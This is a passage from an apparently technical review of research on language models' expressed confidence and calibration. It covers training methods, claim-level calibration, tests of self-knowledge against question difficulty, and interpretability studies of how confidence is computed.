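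Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, then tested them on four other datasets covering science, sports, multi-step reasoning and school exams. The table shows averages across those four datasets. Its last row shows a constant equal to CogAlign's accuracy on the training datasets.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: ECE | Llama-3-8B: AUROC | Mistral-7B: ECE | Mistral-7B: AUROC |
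|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| CogAlign, accuracy as target | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| CogAlign | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Constant | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

CogAlign's ECE is no better than the constant's, because the new datasets were about as difficult as the old ones. Its higher AUROC is evidence of transfer, but simpler targets achieved most of that gain. Li and colleagues say that CogAlign beat every other method on the new datasets with Llama. But its ECE on the sports questions was 0.14, worse than Rewarding Doubt's 0.08.

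Another test compared questions that Llama always got right with questions it always got wrong in varied ways. Before training, its average stated confidence was 99% on the first group and 93% on the second. After CogAlign, the averages were 91% and 54%. The gap is much wider, but 54% is still far too high for questions the model never answered correctly. The test left out questions where Llama repeated the same wrong answer, so it doesn't show whether CogAlign helps with those mistakes, which were the reason for developing it.

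### One response, many claims

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a single confidence figure is hard to interpret when a response mixes solid facts with guesses. RLMF gives each sentence its own figure, but its test responses were at most 256 tokens long, and it checks correctness only for the response as a whole.

Whole-response grades provide little information about individual claims. Wu and colleagues tried training claim-level confidence by combining the confidence figures for all the claims in a response into one, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. Suppose a response has ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole response has a 60% chance of being right, and multiplication gives the correct figure. But if all ten claims depend on the same fact and are right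 or wrong together, the whole response has a 95% chance. Training on the product would then push each claim's confidence up to 99.5%, because ten figures of 99.5% multiply to 95%.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead checks every claim against outside sources and trains the model's confidence in that claim to match the result. The model can then leave out claims it is unsure of. For models that developers can't retrain, *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) splits the finished response into claims of at most 15 words, scores each with a separate verifier, and rescales the scores.

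Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model without labeling claims. They call a text calibrated if someone who reads it can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This definition ties calibration to decisions, because a reader with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the expected loss from a choice.

They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, using questions from TriviaQA turned into requests for a paragraph. First, they sampled many paragraphs per request and had a larger model summarize them, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They fine-tuned Llama on the summaries. In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph, and a trained "reader" model used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The main reward was

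$$R = \log f_y,$$

where *f*ᵧ is the probability the reader gave to the right answer. Deliberate mistakes don't pay under this reward, because a paragraph that leads the reader away from the right answer always scores worse. However, each paragraph's reward depends on a single question, so training doesn't directly check the paragraph's other claims.

On new TriviaQA questions, the trained model had a much lower ECE than models trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy, both for human readers and for a reader simulated by a language model. The advantage carried over to school science and biomedical questions, though only the simulated reader made forecasts there. The factual models were easy to beat on calibration because they never learned to express doubt. The reinforcement learning stage also improved on the fine-tuned model, which did express doubt, and that comparison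 is better evidence that the reward helped.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

Band and colleagues then asked the models to write short biographies of 500 people, a task that was not part of their training. They used Anthropic's Claude 2 to split each biography into claims, remove subjective ones and check the rest against Wikipedia passages. They also used Claude to assign each claim a probability based on the percentage or phrase that expressed the model's confidence. They pooled the claims from all the biographies to calculate accuracy and ECE.

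Each of these steps can introduce errors. In one biography, the model wrote that it was 75% confident that an engineer had been chief designer for "Formula 1 teams like Ferrari and McLaren". If the judge splits this into two claims and gives each 75%, it changes the meaning, because each claim must be at least as likely as both together. The judge may also mark a true claim as false if the retrieved passages don't mention it.

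Random marking errors distort measured calibration in a predictable way. Suppose a judge marks 10% of true claims as wrong and 10% of false claims as right. If a perfectly calibrated model makes claims with 90% confidence, the judge will mark only 82% of them as right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Of the claims made with 10% confidence, it will mark 18% as right. The model would appear overconfident about its high-confidence claims and underconfident about its low-confidence ones, and training on these marks would make its calibration worse by pushing its stated confidence towards 82% and 18%.

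Measuring faithfulness doesn't require checking facts, but it has a similar problem. RLMF's judge only checks whether a sentence is consistent with another response, and Liu and colleagues found it almost always right on 300 examples they checked by hand. In long answers, however, different responses may cover different facts, so a detail that the other responses leave out could get a low or middling score even if the model is highly confident in it.

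On the biographies, both models trained by Band and colleagues had lower ECE and higher accuracy than the models trained only for factuality, and reinforcement learning again improved on fine-tuning alone. This is some of the best evidence that training on short trivia questions can make expressed confidence better calibrated in a different kind of writing. The accuracy gain is less impressive because Band and colleagues attribute at least part of it to vaguer claims. A model that writes "he worked in motor racing" instead of naming a team and a year is more likely to be right, but the reader learns less.

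## What the trained confidence tracks: the model's knowledge or the question's difficulty

Suppose a model trained on trivia gives 20% confidence in its answer about a minor medieval bishop. Training may have taught it to report an internal signal that it doesn't know the fact. Or it may have learned that models usually get questions about obscure people wrong, in which case it would give 20% even if it happened to know this one. Either habit would improve its score in training, so good calibration on familiar questions doesn't show which one it learned.

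The two possibilities lead to different predictions about new domains. A signal that reflects the model's knowledge could work the same way in law as in trivia. In a subject where the model has less knowledge, the signal would be weak more often, and confidence would fall by about the right amount. Ranking and calibration would then both carry over. Signs of difficulty depend more on the domain, since an obscure name suggests a hard question in trivia but is irrelevant in algebra. Even signs that work in every domain would miss a model's own peculiarities, such as a gap in a subject that is easy for other models.

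A model that rates a finished answer can also check it against what it knows about the world, as it could with anyone else's answer. The predictor that Kapoor and colleagues trained did much worse when they swapped wrong answers into its training data, so it had learned more than which questions tend to be answered wrongly.

### Two models that know different things

Kadavath and colleagues tested for self-knowledge by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pre-training data. They trained one on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset and the other on a single copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained both on TriviaQA to predict P(IK), the probability of knowing the answer to a question.

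Models A and B succeeded and failed on many of the same questions. A good estimate of A's success on those questions is also a good estimate of B's, so Kadavath and colleagues looked at the test questions that only one model got right.

| Test questions | Model A's mean P(IK) | Model B's mean P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

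Each model had a higher average P(IK) on the questions that it alone could answer. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have a higher average on the same group of questions. The gaps, 0.055 and 0.068, are unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of each would be under 0.03 even if the P(IK) values were spread as widely as possible.

But the gap is only about six points, so the two groups largely overlap. Each model's average confidence stayed below 50% even on the questions it got right.

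The crossed pattern could also arise without the models examining their own knowledge. Model B might have been better at popular culture, for example, because of its pre-training data. Any model trained on B's results could then learn that B does well on that topic, without access to B's internals. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training each model on both sets of results. The table gives AUROC.

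| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Starting from B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

They call the outcome mixed but encouraging, because B predicted its own results better than A did, while A had no advantage in predicting its own. B may lead partly because it is a slightly better starting point for any prediction. Averaging the two columns removes that effect and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for a model predicting its own results. It therefore seems that another model could learn most of what P(IK) training teaches from the same grades.

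### Judging other models' answers

In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B was better than LLaMA-2-7B at telling LLaMA-2's right answers from its wrong ones. They infer that the uncertainty these models learn to express is probably not specific to the model.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. P(IK) is estimated before the model answers, while Kapoor and colleagues' predictor takes the answer as input. Mistral is the stronger model, so it may know more of the right answers, which would help it judge any model's answers. That advantage could outweigh a signal available only to LLaMA-2, so the result doesn't rule out such a signal.

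Xiao and colleagues ran a broader comparison, in which every model predicted its own correctness and that of every other model. They found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, with or without the answer shown. Fine-tuning might have hidden an advantage, so they also tested models without fine-tuning, using five judges and five judged models. Again, models had no systematic advantage in judging themselves. This is good evidence against a large advantage, but a difference of 0.013 in AUROC would be easy to miss among models of unequal ability.

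*Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports a similar result with probes on internal activity. For two of the three models, a probe on the model's own activity did about as well on the full test sets of factual questions as a probe on another model's activity. On mathematics, it had no advantage. But full test sets include the questions on which the models succeed or fail together, which is the problem Kadavath and colleagues avoided.

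### Holding difficulty constant

Another way to separate the two explanations is to compare only questions that are equally hard for other models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates a model's chance of success from its record on similar tasks. The paper scores each question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it. The estimate's AUROC was 0.08 higher than that of the model's stated confidence across all pairs of questions, and 0.05 higher across pairs with the same difficulty score.

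Part of what makes a question hard for one model is specific to that model, and its own record captures some of this, while another model's record did not. The difficulty score has only four values, so questions with the same score can still differ in difficulty. The information came from a record of past results, so a model could learn its own strengths this way without any internal sense of what it knows.

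Without special training, a model's confidence seems to reflect both its knowledge and the question's difficulty. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' self-rated confidence with the subject's fame and with whether the model had known the fact. GPT-4o's confidence correlated at 0.31 with fame and 0.21 with knowledge. For Claude, both correlations were about 0.38. Among obscure subjects, confidence no longer tracked fame but still correlated at 0.13 with knowledge. This is evidence that confidence partly reflects knowledge of individual facts, though knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence there.

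The training targets may also reflect how hard a problem is for models in general. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* that the variation in meaning among a model's sampled answers was strongly associated with this general difficulty, even among problems the model had solved. Training confidence on agreement among samples, as Steyvers and colleagues did, could therefore teach a model something about general difficulty as well as about itself.

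### What training changes inside the model

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after reinforcement learning on its stated confidence, using the same reward as RLCR. Average confidence fell from 87% to 40%, close to the accuracy of 36%, and ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

A "logit lens" shows where in the model the confidence figure takes shape. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's activity is converted into a prediction. The logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers as well, which shows what figure the model would write if processing stopped there. Before training, most of the probability was on high figures by the last layer, for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted the probability to low figures for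 many wrong answers.

Guo and colleagues measured, layer by layer, how similarly internal activity was arranged in the two versions of the model. At the tokens that express confidence, similarity stayed close to its maximum of 1 in every layer. They conclude that training sharpened an existing confidence signal, mainly by changing how the late layers turn it into a number.

They also trained a version that flags doubtful steps while it reasons. Its weights changed by a similar amount, but its late-layer activity became much less like the original model's. The similarity measure can therefore detect a change in activity, but it could still miss a small one in the part that sets the confidence figure.

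All of these measurements are correlational: they show where the two models differ but not which difference improves calibration. Guo and colleagues also tried an intervention, patching, which overwrites the activity at one token and measures the effect on the output. Patching the confidence digit had almost no effect, while patching random points in the reasoning had a larger one. This is consistent with a confidence signal that builds up over the whole response, but they treat the result as suggestive because each patch changed only one token.

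In their sampling results, the correlation between a question's average stated confidence and the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 0.31 to 0.56 after training, while the typical spread of confidence between attempts at the same question fell from 12 points to 6. The model's stated confidence had become a better indicator of which questions it tends to get wrong, and it depended less on the particular attempt.

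### Changing confidence directly

A stronger test is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its stated confidence changes too. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this with steering, which here meant adding a high-confidence or low-confidence pattern to the activity at a chosen token. Adding the pattern just after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, but adding it at the first token of the answer had no effect. The model therefore seems to store a confidence signal once the answer is complete and retrieve it when it writes its confidence figure.

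*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) combines steering with probes on three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A probe gives each part of a model's internal activity a weight, so it defines a direction in the space of possible activity. Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to how often the model got each question right over 50 attempts, and another to the confidence it stated. Both probes worked, but in Qwen2.5-7B their directions were almost perpendicular. Miao and Ungar argue that the model contains good information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating confidence. The probe results alone are correlational evidence, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

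For the intervention, the researchers gave a model the same question under 11 prompts that called for different levels of confidence. They averaged the model's activity when it stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted its average activity when it stated less than 25%. Because both averages came from the same question, the question's difficulty largely canceled out. They averaged these differences over many questions to get a single direction, which they then added to or subtracted from the model's activity while it wrote its confidence.

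They built the direction from math problems and tested it on TriviaQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The table shows average stated confidence on TriviaQA, and the results on the other two were similar.

| Model | Direction subtracted | No change | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 24% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 41% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 64% |

The intervention works across datasets, although only weakly in Qwen. It raises or lowers confidence whether or not the model is right, so it shows only that different subjects share a control for the level of confidence, not that they share a signal of accuracy.

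Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set the amount of steering for each question. ECE on math problems fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. They report this improvement only on the math dataset they used to fit the probe and the steering strengths. For the method to improve calibration on a new subject, the probe would also have to work there, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a similar direction from trivia was close to useless on math word problems.

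### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

Stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge or the question's difficulty. A chat model receives a conversation with markers that separate the user's messages from its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) placed the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct.

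Six open models tested on MMLU had higher average confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own. The difference was 16 points for the probability of "True", 18 points for a stated percentage and 27 points for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The experiment directly changed the answer's placement in the prompt, so the placement caused the difference.

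The test covered all four options for each question, including those the model would never have chosen, so "own" refers to where the answer appeared rather than who wrote it. The bias also appeared on math problems and on MMLU questions without answer options.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence, which improved calibration without training. But almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped in their main test, because only one option in four is right and the models' confidence in the four options added up to well over 100%, whether the answer was presented as the user's or the model's. They don't report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the gain may come entirely from lower confidence overall.

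### Why ranking carries over better than calibration

A model can rank its answers in a new domain using any signal that tends to be higher for right answers. That signal can come from the question's general difficulty, the model's knowledge of its own strengths, or a check of the finished answer. Calibration also requires converting the signal into the right probability, and the correct conversion can change with the domain.

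Suppose the model's right answers get the same spread of confidence in the new domain as in the old one, and so do its wrong answers, but accuracy changes from *a* to *a*′. An answer that deserved confidence *p* before now deserves *p*′, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}.$$

The last factor is the same for every answer, so AUROC doesn't change, as in the earlier example of accuracy shift. But correcting the figures requires the new accuracy, which the model doesn't have.

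A reliable signal of the model's own knowledge would avoid this problem, because the same signal strength would mean the same chance of being right on every dataset. In practice, trained models fall between these two cases. They usually lower their confidence on harder datasets, but by too little, as the RLCR model did on SimpleQA. This suggests that any signal of self-knowledge they have is too weak to determine their confidence by itself.

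The studies of internal activity are consistent with this account. If training mainly adjusts how late layers convert an internal signal into a stated confidence, it will tune that conversion to the model's accuracy on the training questions. The steering and placement experiments show that stated confidence can also change a lot while the question and answer stay the same.

But a faulty conversion can't explain why AUROC often falls in new domains too. After training on science questions, P(IK) ranked GSM8K questions no better than chance, so the learned signal itself had failed to carry over. No correction that preserved the order of the confidence scores could have helped. The two-model experiment doesn't show whether self-knowledge would carry over better, because Kadavath and colleagues ran it only on trivia, the subject they had trained on. Repeating it on a subject absent from training,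 using only questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, would test this directly.
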